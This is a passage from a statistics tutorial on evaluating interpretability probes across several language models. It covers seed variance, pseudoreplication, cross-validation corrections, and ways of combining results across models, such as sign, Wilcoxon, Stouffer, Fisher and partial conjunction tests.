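Suppose the researcher now trains ten probes, each with a new seed, on each of her seven models, for 70 scores in total. To judge how precise their average is, she has to separate variation between models from variation between reruns. Let σ_model be the standard deviation of the true effect across models, and σ_seed the standard deviation of scores across reruns within one model.

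Each score is the overall average, plus a deviation for the model, plus a deviation for the run. Averaging *S* runs of one model divides the variance between runs by *S*. But the model's own deviation is the same in every run, so rerunning the probe doesn't reduce it. Averaging over *M* models then divides both parts by *M*:

variance of the mean = σ²_model/M + σ²_seed/(M × S).

As an invented example, suppose σ_model is 1.5 points and σ_seed is 1 point. (The seven scores in her original table vary less, with a standard deviation of about 1.0.) With one seed per model, the variance is 2.25/7 + 1/7 = 0.464, so the standard error is √0.464 = 0.68 points.

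| Design | Standard error of the mean effect |
|---|---|
| 7 models, 1 seed each | 0.68 |
| 7 models, 10 seeds each | 0.58 |
| 7 models, unlimited seeds | 0.57 |
| 14 models, 1 seed each | 0.48 |
| 70 runs wrongly treated as independent | 0.22 |

Ten times as many runs reduce the standard error by only 15%, and adding more seeds would never bring it below 0.57. Adding seven more models with one seed each would reduce it further and take only 14 runs in total, instead of 70. The false figure of 0.22 comes from dividing the total variance, 2.25 + 1 = 3.25, by 70 and taking the square root. This is pseudoreplication again, with runs in place of prompts. The correlation between two runs of the same model is 2.25/3.25 = 0.69, so by the design effect formula, the 70 runs carry about as much information as ten independent ones.

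If her claim is only about models A to G, she can treat them as fixed and leave out σ_model. The standard error of their average effect is then 1/√70 = 0.12. So 0.22 is too small for a claim about models in general and too large for one about these seven.

She can estimate both components from her 70 scores. The average of the seven within-model variances estimates σ²_seed. The variance of the seven model averages estimates σ²_model + σ²_seed/10, so she subtracts a tenth of the first estimate to get σ²_model. With only one seed per model, she couldn't separate the two components. If she needs only the standard error, she can average the ten scores for each model and divide the standard deviation of the seven averages by √7, which accounts for both components.

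Running more seeds is worthwhile when reruns vary a lot. If σ_seed were 4.4 points, ten seeds per model would reduce the standard error from 1.76 to 0.77.

The formula leaves out the error from her choice of test prompts. All 70 probes are tested on the same 1,000 prompts, so if those prompts are unusually easy, every run scores too high. Adding seeds doesn't reduce this error, and adding models reduces it only to the extent that different prompts are easy for different models. In the earlier example, with a correlation of 0.1 between variants of a template, this error was 2.69 points for each model, far more than the 1 point assumed here for seeds.

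### Why ten folds are not ten runs

Cross-validation gives several scores without changing the seed, but these scores do not come from independent runs. With ten folds, any two of the probes share eight of their nine training parts, so a quirk in the data tends to affect both. Repeating the procedure with new divisions barely helps, as Combrisson and Jerbi found, because it adds scores but no new data.

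In 2003, Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio proposed a simple correction. Suppose the *J* fold scores each have variance σ² and a correlation of ρ with one another. The true variance of their average is σ²[1 + (J − 1)ρ]/J, which is the design effect again. But correlated scores also lie closer together than independent ones, so the variance the researcher calculates from them is on average only σ²(1 − ρ). To get from the second figure to the first, she has to multiply by

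1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ),

where the usual formula has just 1/J. Nadeau and Bengio set ρ to the share of the data in each test set. For ten folds that is 0.1, so ρ/(1 − ρ) is 1/9, which is also the ratio of test examples to training examples. The multiplier rises from 0.1 to 0.211, and the standard error grows by √2.11 ≈ 1.45.

Suppose a probe's accuracy across ten folds averages two points above chance, with a standard deviation of three points. The usual standard error is 3/√10 = 0.95, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.03. The corrected standard error is 1.38, which raises the p-value to 0.09. The correction matters even more when a researcher repeats ten-fold cross-validation ten times and treats the 100 scores as independent. The usual standard error is then 0.30, while the corrected one is 1.04.

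Nadeau and Bengio derived their correction for repeated random splits and assumed a value for ρ, so the correction is only a rule of thumb for ordinary cross-validation. It also assumes independent examples, so all variants of a template still have to stay in the same fold.

### A study with seven seeds per model

Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, used far more seeds than most probing studies, and the results show both the value and the limits of seeds. Carmichael tested whether activations reveal a language model's mistakes when its own confidence doesn't. For each token in a collection of Wikipedia articles, Carmichael measured the model's loss, which is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. A regression then predicted this loss from the model's confidence and the magnitude of the activation vector. The probe learned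 to identify tokens whose loss was higher than the regression predicted.

The reported score is a partial rank correlation, which measures how well the probe's output ranks tokens by loss after removing what confidence and vector size explain. A probe that adds nothing scores zero. In the smallest GPT-2 model, the correlation was 0.514 before this adjustment and 0.289 after it. Across 14 models from six families, the adjustment removed an average of 60% of the original correlation, ranging from 44% to 76%.

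The 60% figure depends on how one measures confidence. Carmichael used the probability of the model's top choice. Adding the entropy of the output lowered the GPT-2 correlation further, to 0.211. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the correlation fell from 0.650 to 0.240 with the standard adjustment and to 0.103 with entropy added, 84% below its original value. Output confidence therefore accounts for most of what these probes detect, and in some models nearly all of it.

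The remaining effect has limited practical value. When the GPT-2 probe flags 20% of tokens, the errors it catches that a confidence-based monitor misses make up 14.9% of all errors. Flagging tokens at random would yield 13.0%.

To choose a layer, Carmichael first trained a probe at every layer using seed 42 and shortlisted up to five layers, then trained seven new probes at each, using seeds 43 to 49, and reported the layer with the highest average. This protects less against picking a layer that scored well by chance than choosing the layer on separate prompts would. All eight seeds used the same text, so a layer that happened to suit that text would score well with every seed, and the seeds used for the final choice were also used for the reported scores. The resulting bias seems small, since the top three layers differed by less than 0.015. On fresh test text, scores for 12 models differed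 from the reported ones by 4.3% on average, and nine of the 12 were lower.

The study also includes a real example of the mistake in the invented example. An analysis that counts each of the 119 runs (seven seeds for each of 17 models) as a separate observation gives p = 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ for differences between model families. A permutation test on the 17 model averages gives p = 0.053. Carmichael warns that the first p-value is too small because runs of the same model aren't independent, and doesn't rely on it.

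In a separate test, Carmichael trained 20 probes with different seeds on one layer of GPT-2. Their scores ranged only from 0.279 to 0.284, and the 95% interval for the average was 0.2817 to 0.2827. Seed agreement, the average correlation between the outputs of two probes on the same tokens, was 0.993. Carmichael notes that the interval covers only variation from the probe's initialisation, not from the choice of text or the training of GPT-2. When Carmichael resampled documents for Qwen 2.5 7B, the interval ran from 0.215 to 0.270.

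Results were less consistent in Qwen 2.5 14B, where four seeds scored near 0.185 and three near 0.251. None of the seven runs scored close to the reported average of 0.214, and running a single seed would have revealed only one of the two values. Since a linear probe should have one best solution, the most likely explanation is that training stopped too early. Checking this would require the probes' weights, which the study didn't keep.

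### Stable but wrong

The most instructive result in Carmichael's paper is about Qwen 2.5 0.5B, a small model with 896 activations per token. The study trained probes on seven different amounts of text, measured in examples per activation:

| Training examples per activation | Average score over seven seeds |
|---|---|
| 150 to 450 | 0.145 to 0.153 |
| 600 | 0.215 |
| 800 | 0.232 |
| 1,000 | 0.248 |

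At 150 examples per activation, the standard deviation across seeds was only 0.005, which gives a standard error of about 0.002 for seven seeds. Yet the score was roughly 0.1 lower than with 1,000 examples. Carmichael treats scores up to 0.15 as too low to count as a signal, so a researcher with the smaller data set could have concluded from seven nearly identical runs that the model had little or no signal. Increasing the data to 450 examples wouldn't have revealed the error, because the score hardly changed.

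Small seed variance is therefore no evidence that an estimate is correct. All seven probes learned from the same insufficient data and failed in the same way, so more seeds would only have narrowed the interval around the wrong number. At 600 examples the estimate was better, but the seeds varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.020. To detect this problem, a researcher has to vary the amount of training data over a wide range and see whether the score levels off. Here it was still rising at the largest amount.

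The standard amount of data, 350 examples per activation, would have been too little for Qwen 2.5 0.5B, which raises a question about the paper's main claim that some architectures lose the signal during training. Three Pythia models with 24 layers and 16 attention heads per layer scored about 0.10, while the other six scored between 0.21 and 0.38. For Pythia 410M, the smallest of the three, the standard amount is about 358,000 tokens, and Qwen's score was still low at 403,000. Carmichael says that the low-scoring models stay low with much more data. The amount needed also clearly varies, since GPT-2 reached 0.288 with only about 270,000 tokens. But the paper reports the full range of data sizes only for Qwen, and the same test on Pythia 410M would be worth running.

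Varying the probe seed also doesn't measure how much scores would differ in another pretraining run. Carmichael measured Pythia 1.4B at several points during training. The score was 0.113 after 32,000 steps, 0.214 after 64,000 and 0.125 after 128,000. The standard deviation across probe seeds never exceeded 0.007. If training had ended at 64,000 steps, the model would have been in the healthy group. The three low-scoring models come from three separate training runs, which is some evidence that the result isn't a fluke of one run. PolyPythias includes ten copies of Pythia 410M, so anyone with the probing code could check whether all ten score near 0.10.

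The choice of training text also affected the score. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a probe trained on Wikipedia text scored 0.191 when tested on ordinary web pages, while one trained on web pages scored −0.029 on the same kind of text. Retraining either probe with new seeds would not have revealed this difference.

### Reruns that changed a result

A single rerun can overturn a finding. Xu removed attention heads that copy repeated patterns from three larger models and measured how well the models could still continue such a pattern. As a control, Xu removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers, which should make little difference. Pythia 1B normally got 4% of the test sequences right, but it got 36% after Xu removed the first random set of heads.

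On its own, the 36% result would suggest that those layers contain heads that suppress the copying ability. Xu repeated the control with eight more random choices, which averaged 8% and ranged from 0.65% to 28%, so the original result was the highest of the nine. The lowest would have been just as misleading, because it would have suggested that removing almost any heads from those layers destroys the ability. Xu looked for a mechanism behind the 36% and couldn't find one.

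In the other two models, the first seed had given a typical result. For OLMo 1B, it gave 0.90%, and the eight reruns averaged 1.12%. Xu concludes that one seed is enough when a control has a small effect in the expected direction, and recommends at least five otherwise. But under this rule, researchers would check surprising controls and accept convenient ones. A control may also appear to have no effect because of a lucky draw, as the wide range for Pythia 1B shows. Running five seeds for every control would avoid this.

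Fixing the seed doesn't guarantee the same result on another machine. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested methods for detecting when an edit to a model's activations produces the right answer through an artificial pathway that the researchers had planted. They ran one GPT-2 experiment on two graphics processors with the same code and seed. One method's AUROC fell from 0.72 on one processor to 0.51, roughly chance, on the other, and three others fell by about 0.1.

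The second processor changed the task as well as the scores. On the first, 246 of 1,024 successful edits worked through the planted pathway, compared with 66 of 853 on the second. Liu and Chen attribute this to steps in which tiny numerical differences can grow, such as the search for the best edit. With 66 positive cases, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.04, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain a drop of 0.21. When they scored the same methods on all edits, successful or not, no method's score changed by more than 0.05. A fully trained linear probe involves no such search and should be much less sensitive to hardware, but a researcher who publishes results from a single machine can easily check this on another.

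Fine-tuning seeds can affect scores more than the choice of test questions does. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained a 36-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. They spent weeks comparing data sets and training methods before they repeated one configuration with new seeds. The three runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. This 7.7-point range was larger than any improvement they had been trying to explain, and they withdrew five conclusions.

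They estimate the sampling error from their 1,000 test questions at ±3.4 points and the variation between training runs at roughly twice that. If ±3.4 is the usual 95% margin, the standard error is 1.7 points, and the standard deviation across seeds, 4.4 points, is about two and a half times as large. With only three runs, the 95% interval for that standard deviation extends from 2.3 to 27.7 points, and the estimate depends heavily on the one bad run. The model from that run also failed to give its answer in the requested format 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others, so some of the lost accuracy may have little to do with reasoning.

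Other measurements from the same three runs were stable. All three models reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning was 132 to 152 words long. A researcher therefore can't measure seed variation for one outcome and assume that it applies to another. Kirouane and Petrocheilos also kept one accuracy result, a 6.9-point difference between two training methods. The difference is smaller than the range across seeds, but the comparison uses 15 separately trained models (p = 0.0008), so it already includes the variation between runs.

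A finding about which parts of a model matter can be less stable than a score. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied methods that search for circuits, the small sets of connections that seem to produce a particular behaviour. They varied the data rather than the seed, repeating each search on 100 random resamples of the prompts. The overlap between two circuits, measured as the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one, averaged 0.56 over three models and three tasks. At that overlap, two circuits of 20 connections each would share about 14.

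Circuits found with freshly generated or paraphrased prompts overlapped more, at about 0.8. This is odd, since new prompts should vary at least as much as resampled ones. The paraphrasing test left out one of the three tasks, which may partly explain the result. Changing the method's settings had the largest effect, and in one case reduced the overlap with a typical circuit to 0.07.

Méloux and colleagues attribute the instability to how much a connection's estimated importance varies from prompt to prompt, and to the cutoff the method then applies, which allows a tiny change in a score to add or remove a connection. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap across at least 100 resamples is above 0.8.

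Choosing the best layer for a probe involves the same kind of cutoff. If layers 14, 15 and 16 score almost equally well, a few prompts can change which one ranks first, even when the probe's accuracy barely changes. Before the researcher claims that model F holds the information at layer 15, she can resample her templates 100 times, choose the layer again each time, and report how often layer 15 ranks first.

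## Combining the seven results into one test

Correcting for multiple tests makes each individual result weaker evidence as more models are added, but extra models can strengthen the evidence overall if their results agree. All seven probes in the invented table scored above 50%, including C, E and G, whose p-values were above 0.05. If none of the models had the information, we would expect some scores below 50%. A combined test turns this agreement into a single p-value, but that p-value can be far too small if the results aren't independent, and results from probes tested on the same prompts usually aren't.

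### The sign test

The sign test counts how many probes scored above 50% and ignores the size of each effect. Under the null hypothesis, a probe is about as likely to score above 50% as below it. If the seven results are independent, the probability that all seven score above 50% is about (1/2)⁷ = 1/128, or 0.0078. A two-sided test also counts the case where all seven score below 50%, which doubles the p-value to 0.0156.

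No data from seven models can give a smaller p-value than this, because seven out of seven is the best possible result. The minimum depends only on the number of models, and it limits how many tests a perfect score can survive under a Bonferroni correction at 0.05:

| Models | Smallest one-sided p | Smallest two-sided p | Most one-sided tests | Most two-sided tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0313 | 0.0625 | 1 | none |
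| 6 | 0.0156 | 0.0313 | 3 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.0078 | 0.0156 | 6 | 3 |
| 8 | 0.0039 | 0.0078 | 12 | 6 |
| 9 | 0.0020 | 0.0039 | 25 | 12 |
| 10 | 0.0010 | 0.0020 | 51 | 25 |

If the researcher ran a sign test for each of seven concepts, such as truth, grammaticality and harmfulness, none could pass a Bonferroni correction, however strong the signals were. The tests can pass with enough additional models or fewer concepts. Martorell and Bianchi studied four states in eight models and found that the probe score for wellbeing was positively associated with the model's own rating in all eight, and significantly in six. A two-sided sign test on the eight positive associations gives p = 0.0078, or 0.031 after correcting for the four states, if the eight results are independent.

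With seven models, the test also allows no exceptions. The probability of six or more heads in seven coin flips is 8/128 = 0.0625, so a single probe below 50% makes the result non-significant at the 0.05 level. With eight models, the test would allow one exception (p = 0.035).

The sign test can have more power than the individual tests. A probe with a true accuracy of 53% on 1,000 independent prompts scores above 50% about 97% of the time. If the errors of seven such probes were independent, all seven would score above 50% about 81% of the time, while each probe has only a 60% chance of being significant by itself.

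The coin-flip assumption can fail even when the models are independent. For instance, small cross-validated probes often score above 50% without any signal. If each probe had a 60% chance of scoring above 50% by luck, all seven would do so 2.8% of the time, rather than the 0.8% expected from fair coin flips.

The sign test also discards a lot of information because it ignores the size of each difference. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to separate right answers from wrong ones, then pushed six models' activations along the direction the probes had found. In all six, the error rate was 2.8 to 10.0 percentage points lower when they pushed towards the "correct" side than when they pushed towards the "wrong" side. The sign test gives p = 1/64 = 0.016 for this result, and it would give the same value if every difference had been 0.1 points.

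### Adding ranks

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test uses some of this information. The researcher ranks the seven effects from smallest to largest, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks of the negative ones. In the invented data the total is zero. Only one of the 128 possible patterns of signs gives zero, so the smallest p-value is again 1/128. A table from Durham University, *Values for the Wilcoxon signed-rank Test*, has no critical value for seven observations at the two-sided 1% level, because no result can reach that level. With five or fewer pairs, a two-sided test can't reach 5%, so GraphPad's *Why can't the Wilcoxon matched pair test ever report a P value* says the test has "zero power".

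The ranks help when one model's result has the opposite sign from the rest, because they take the size of that result into account. If model E had scored 1.2 points below chance instead of above it, the negative ranks would add up to 1. Two of the 128 patterns give a total of 1 or less, so p would be 0.016, compared with 0.0625 for the sign test. If model F had been 4.1 points below chance, the total would be 7 and p would be 19/128 = 0.15. Teaching notes from McGill University explain that the sign test is coarser. With four observations, it has five possible results and the signed-rank test has 11. With seven, they have eight and 29.

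In practice the two tests often agree. *Multilingual Reasoning Cascades Need More Context* (2026) compared a multilingual method with and without added context, treating each language as one observation. For Llama 3.1 8B, the added context significantly improved results on eight of ten datasets by the sign test and nine by the signed-rank test, after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The sign test left out languages where the two versions tied. Leaving out a tie raises the smallest possible p-value, so if the seventh probe got exactly 500 answers right, the researcher would have six models and a minimum p-value of 1/64.

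The signed-rank test assumes that the differences are symmetric around their centre, though many researchers choose it because they think it makes no assumptions. Urbano (2026), in *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test*, reviewed 25 statistics textbooks and found 18 that describe non-parametric methods, which include this test, as making no assumptions of one kind or another. Urbano argues that symmetry is a stronger requirement than that of the t-test, the usual alternative, which needs only the average to follow a bell curve approximately. Averages of large samples do so for almost any data, but seven models aren't a large sample, so this argument is much less reassuring here.

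### Three tests that use more of the data

A t-test across models compares the average effect with the spread between models. The seven effects average 2.84 points, with a standard deviation of 1.02. The standard error is 1.02/√7 = 0.39, so t = 2.84/0.39 ≈ 7.4, and the two-sided p-value is about 0.0003. With seven observations, t follows a curve with heavier tails than the bell curve, because the standard deviation is itself uncertain. The calculation does not directly use the number of prompts. It assumes that the seven effects are independent and come from a roughly bell-shaped distribution.

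That second assumption is impossible to check with seven models. Suppose the effect were +1 point in nine of every ten models and −9 points in the tenth. The average effect would be zero, but 48% of samples of seven would contain only positive effects. In those samples, both the t-test and the signed-rank test would tend to indicate a positive average.

Stouffer's method combines the z-values. Under the null hypothesis, each z has a variance of 1, so the sum of seven independent ones has a variance of 7. The researcher adds the seven z-values from her first table and divides by √7:

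12.59/√7 = 4.76, which gives p ≈ 0.000001.

Because every probe answered 1,000 prompts, she would get exactly the same z by treating the results as one probe's answers to 7,000 prompts, with 3,699 right. The weakness is that she wrote only 1,000 prompts, and all seven probes answered the same ones.

Fisher's method combines the p-values. If the null hypothesis is true, a p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and −2 times its natural logarithm follows a chi-squared distribution with 2 degrees of freedom, which has an average of 2. Seven independent ones add up to a chi-squared value with 14 degrees of freedom and an average of 14. The invented p-values give

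−2 × (ln 0.0048 + ln 0.0081 + … + ln 0.2239) = 48.7,

and the probability of a total that high is about 0.00001.

Stouffer's and Fisher's methods both need a correct p-value for each model and independence between models. They also need one-sided p-values if the claim has a direction. Combining two-sided p-values could give a significant result even if four models showed an effect in one direction and three showed the opposite effect.

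### Seven probes on the same prompts

All seven scores come from the same 1,000 prompts, so an unusually easy set would raise all of them together. *Stouffer's Test in a Large Scale Simultaneous Hypothesis Testing* describes the same problem in a carcinogen study that compared each of three chemicals with the same control group. An unusual control group would skew all three comparisons in the same direction, so the three p-values were not independent.

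The researcher can measure this dependence in her own data. For two probes with accuracies near 50%, the correlation between their right-or-wrong scores is about twice the share of prompts on which they agree, minus 1. Agreement on half the prompts therefore gives a correlation of about zero, and agreement on 75% gives about 0.5. The sampling errors in the two accuracies, which come from testing on one particular set of prompts, have the same correlation. In the earlier comparison, each probe agreed with the word-count classifier on about 70% of prompts, which is a correlation of about 0.4, so 0.5 between two probes is quite plausible.

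For Stouffer's method, seven models with a correlation of 0.5 between their results have a design effect of 1 + 6 × 0.5 = 4. They therefore carry as much information as 1.75 independent models. The standard error doubles, so z falls from 4.76 to 2.38 (p ≈ 0.009).

The t-test goes wrong for a different reason. An error that raises all seven scores by the same amount doesn't affect their spread, so the standard error doesn't include it. The correction has the same form as the one for overlapping cross-validation folds. The multiplier 1/7 becomes

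1/7 + 0.5/(1 − 0.5) = 8/7,

which is eight times as large. The standard error grows by √8, t falls to 2.6, and the two-sided p-value rises from 0.0003 to about 0.04. This assumes that the true effect is the same in every model, so that all the spread comes from sampling error.

Correlated errors distort the sign test most. Suppose each probe's error is its own random number minus one shared random number, with all eight drawn independently from the same bell curve. Any two errors then have a correlation of 0.5. All seven errors are positive only if the shared number is the smallest of the eight. Each number is equally likely to be the smallest, so seven positive results out of seven have a probability of 1/8, or 12.5%, under the null hypothesis. The sign test, which assumes independent errors, gives 0.8%.

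Here are the four results as one-sided p-values. For Fisher's method under correlation, the table uses an approximation that Brown published in 1975.

| Test | Result | p if errors are independent | p if errors correlate at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign test | 7 of 7 above chance | 0.008 | 0.125 |
| t-test | t = 7.4 | 0.0002 | 0.02 |
| Stouffer | z = 4.76 | 0.000001 | 0.009 |
| Fisher | 48.7 | 0.00001 | 0.01 |

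The seven effects vary less than we would expect from independent results, which hints that they are dependent. Each has a sampling error of 1.58 points, so independent results should have a standard deviation of roughly 1.58 or more. The observed standard deviation is 1.02, close to the 1.12 or so we would expect with a correlation of 0.5. This evidence is weak, because independent errors would produce a spread this small about 13% of the time. Still, close agreement between models can be a symptom of shared prompts, so it is not always reassuring.

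The figures in the table don't account for the 50 templates. If the variants of a template have a correlation of 0.1, each z-value shrinks by a factor of √2.9 ≈ 1.70. Stouffer's z then falls further, from 2.38 to 1.40, and p rises to 0.08, so two ordinary kinds of dependence are enough to turn a combined p-value of one in a million into a non-significant one.

When a test combines results across both datasets and models, results that share a dataset or a model can be dependent. *Toward Automated Validation of Language Model Synthesized Test Cases using Semantic Entropy* (2024) tested a method for filtering out faulty software tests written by language models. It ran the method on four datasets with four models each and treated the 16 results as paired observations in one signed-rank test. With 16 independent pairs, the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/65,536. If the method's advantage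 depended mainly on the dataset, the four models would tend to agree on each dataset. The study would then have closer to four independent observations, and with four the smallest possible p-value is 1/16.

### Shuffling or resampling all the models together

The researcher could estimate the correlation and adjust each test for it, as above, but it is simpler to repeat the analysis in a way that preserves the correlation. Winkler, Webster and colleagues (2016) recommend synchronised permutations, in which every test uses the same shuffle, in *Non‐parametric combination and related permutation tests for neuroimaging*. This works like the maximum-statistic test for choosing layers, except that for each shuffle the researcher records the seven probes' average accuracy, Stouffer's z or Fisher's total. The shuffled results show how often seven related probes do well together by luck.

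This test's p-value can fall below 1/128 because the test shuffles prompts rather than the signs of the seven models' effects. However, a small p-value is evidence only about these seven models. She still has to shuffle within templates, as she would for a single probe.

Winkler and colleagues compared many ways of combining 2 to 16 tests in simulations with 20 subjects. When only one test contained a real signal, taking the smallest p-value (Tippett's method) worked best. The maximum-statistic test is a version of this method. When several tests contained a signal, Fisher's method was generally the most powerful. A researcher who expects a weak effect in most of her models should therefore combine all seven results, while one who is searching for a single unusual model should use the maximum. She needs to choose between them before she sees the results.

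To test a claim about new templates, she can resample her 50 templates. She draws 50 at random, allowing repeats, calculates the average accuracy of all seven probes on that draw, and repeats this a few thousand times. The standard deviation of these averages is the standard error. Every model has to use the same draw, because separate draws would remove the correlation between models and make the standard error too small. With the correlations assumed above, shared draws would give a standard error of about 2.0 points and a p-value of 0.08, while separate draws would give about 1.0 point and a p-value of 0.003.

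She can also get nearly the same answer without resampling. For each prompt, she averages the seven right-or-wrong scores, so a prompt that five of the seven probes get right scores 0.71. She then calculates the clustered standard error of the mean of these 1,000 averages, as if there were only one probe. She doesn't need to estimate the correlation between models separately, because it already affects how much the averages vary.

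Martorell and Bianchi dealt with shared prompts in both their main analysis and their bootstrap. Each of their eight language models had one conversation on each of the same 100 topics. To bootstrap statistics such as correlations, they resampled whole topics, which keeps the eight conversations on a topic together. Their main statistical model gives each topic its own random intercept, to allow for topics that raise or lower the ratings in all eight language models. It doesn't let the link between rating and probe score vary by topic. If that link were stronger for, say, topics about a sad event, the eight associations for wellbeing would share an error that the intercepts don't remove. Bootstrapping those associations over topics would show whether this matters.

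### At least one model, or at least five?

Fisher designed his method for a series of tests whose results are mostly not significant but whose p-values are "on the whole lower than would often have been obtained by chance". A small combined p-value is evidence against the global null, the hypothesis that none of the models tested has the effect. Rejecting the global null supports only the claim that at least one model has the effect, although researchers often write as if it supported the claim that the effect is general.

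Suppose one probe had scored 59.5% and the other six exactly 50%. Fisher's method would give p ≈ 0.000006, which is smaller than the 0.00001 it gives for the seven results in the invented table. Stouffer's method would give p = 0.012. The t-test across models would give a one-sided p-value of 0.18 (t = 1.0), because an average that depends on a single model is very uncertain.

At the other extreme, the researcher could claim that all seven models have the effect. This requires every p-value to be below 0.05, with no further correction, so model E's 0.224 rules it out. Testing these two claims can give very different results, as Winkler and colleagues show in a brain-scanning study of 12 people who felt painful heat on the face, hand and foot. No part of the body gave a significant result after correction when tested separately. Fisher's and Stouffer's methods found clear activity on both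 sides of the insula, a region involved in pain. The test for a response to all three found a single, barely visible point.

A partial conjunction test covers the claims between "at least one model has the effect" and "all seven do". Its null hypothesis is that fewer than *u* of the seven models have the effect, so rejecting it supports the claim that at least *u* do. Yoav Benjamini and Ruth Heller published a general method in 2008. Dror, Baumer and colleagues applied it to language processing in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (2017) to estimate the number of datasets on which one algorithm beats another.

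If fewer than *u* models have the effect, at least 7 − *u* + 1 don't. The researcher assumes the case most favorable to the null hypothesis, that the models with the *u* − 1 smallest p-values are the ones with the effect. She sets those aside and tests whether chance alone could explain the rest. To test whether at least three models have the effect, she sets aside F and D and tests the remaining five.

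The Bonferroni version multiplies the smallest remaining p-value by the number remaining. Fisher's version applies his method to all the remaining ones. The researcher starts at *u* = 1 and stops at the first p-value above 0.05:

| Claim | Smallest p-value remaining | Bonferroni version | Fisher version |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 7 | 0.0048 (F) | 0.033 | 0.00001 |
| At least 2 | 0.0081 (D) | 0.049 | 0.0002 |
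| At least 3 | 0.0158 (A) | 0.079 | 0.002 |
| At least 4 | 0.0333 (B) | 0.133 | 0.010 |
| At least 5 | 0.0645 (G) | 0.194 | 0.039 |
| At least 6 | 0.0921 (C) | 0.194 | 0.101 |
| All 7 | 0.2239 (E) | 0.224 | 0.224 |

For six models, the Bonferroni calculation gives 0.184, but a stronger claim can't have a smaller p-value than a weaker one, so the table repeats 0.194. Because she stops at the first failure, she doesn't have to correct for testing several values of *u*. The chance of claiming too many models is at most 5%, as long as the version she uses suits her data.

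The Bonferroni version supports an effect in at least two models, and the Fisher version in at least five. Dror and colleagues found a similar split when they compared two programs for analysing sentence structure on seven kinds of text. One program did better on all seven, but only two of the differences were significant, with p-values of 0.005 and 0.038. The other five p-values lay between 0.08 and 0.17. The Bonferroni version supported a difference on one kind of text, and the Fisher version on five. The Fisher version can support more differences than are individually significant because five p-values all below 0.17 would be unlikely by chance.

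Fisher's version can't identify the five models, however, and naming the five with the smallest p-values would carry no guarantee about errors. Identifying individual models requires a method such as Holm's, which here picks D and F.

The Fisher version also requires independent results. Dror and colleagues simulated 100 comparisons with no real effects, about two thirds of which were correlated at 0.2 or 0.5. The Fisher version falsely detected at least one effect in 23% of the simulations, and the Bonferroni version did so in 4.6%. Counting p-values below 0.05 produced a false claim in 94%. They also made 12 comparisons between two classifiers of product reviews, using each test set three times. Ten of the 12 differences were significant, but the Bonferroni version supported only six. They recommend the Fisher version for datasets that share no examples, and the Bonferroni version otherwise.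 The seven models were tested on the same prompts, so on this advice the researcher should use the Bonferroni version and can claim effects in two of them.

She may be able to claim the effect in more than two models by combining the partial conjunction test with joint shuffling. If fewer than four models have the effect, at least one group of four models contains none that do. She can therefore test the global null in every group of four, using the same shuffles for all of them. If she rejects it in all 35 groups, she can claim the effect in at least four models. With Stouffer's method and a correlation of 0.5, the weakest group is B, C, E and G, which gives z = 1.72 and p = 0.043. To claim at least five models, she would need to reject the null in every group of three, but the weakest gives p = 0.07.

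All these counts treat the 1,000 prompts as independent. Once the researcher allows for the templates, the Bonferroni p-value for the claim that at least one model has the effect is 7 × 0.064 = 0.45, and Stouffer's method gives the 0.08 calculated above. She therefore can't yet claim that the effect holds on new templates for even one of her seven models.

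## Generalising from seven models to others

Even if all the researcher's probes work on new templates she writes, she will have shown this only for models A to G. Most readers will want to know about models she didn't test. The standard methods for generalising treat the seven as a random sample from a larger population, but she chose them because anyone can download them, they fit on her hardware and other papers had used them. Before she calculates anything, she has to say which population she wants to generalise to.

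Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that researchers currently have no principled way to generalise from the models they study to language models in general. Trott describes a model by its architecture, starting parameters and training data. Researchers study only a few combinations of these, and they have no theory of which differences matter for which findings.

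It also isn't obvious what counts as finding the same thing in two models. A component might have the same function in both, sit at a similar depth, appear at a similar point in training, interact with other components in the same way, or occupy a similar region of the weights. For a probe, the claim that a label is readable in other models is about function. The claim that it is readable about halfway through their layers is also about position, so it can be false even when the first claim is true.

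As a test case, Trott looked for attention heads that attend to the previous token in four sizes of Pythia with nine seeds each. They appeared in all the models after roughly 1,000 training steps, but their layer varied, even between seeds of the same size. The training curves of different sizes had an average correlation of 0.95, though any two curves that start low and rise once will correlate strongly.

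Trott considers the objection that generalisation is too hard to study because most developers release only one seed. Trott concedes that the problem is even worse, because companies and research groups built the existing models for their own purposes, so they aren't a representative sample of possible models. The question is still important, though, and suites such as Pythia and OLMo 2 allow some progress on it. A study of where something sits in a network also doesn't need checkpoints from training.

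This reply seems right, but it doesn't help someone with seven downloaded models decide what to do. She could define a population that she can list, such as all open models with 1 to 30 billion parameters released in the past year, and draw models from the list at random. Her conclusion would then apply to the models on that list, but not to closed models whose activations she can't read.

### What a positive average shows

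The t-test across the seven models gave a two-sided p-value of 0.0003 before any allowance for shared prompts. This doesn't show that probes like hers generally beat guessing, and Allefeld, Görgen and Haynes (2015) explain why in *Valid population inference for information-based imaging*. Their argument is about classifiers trained on brain scans, but it applies equally to probes.

A probe's measured accuracy can be 48% by chance, but its true accuracy can't be below 50%, because activations can't contain less than no information about a label. If the true accuracy averages 50% across all models, it must be 50% in every model, since none can be below 50% to offset one above it. The t-test's null hypothesis is then the global null, that no model has the effect, and rejecting it shows only that some models in the population do.

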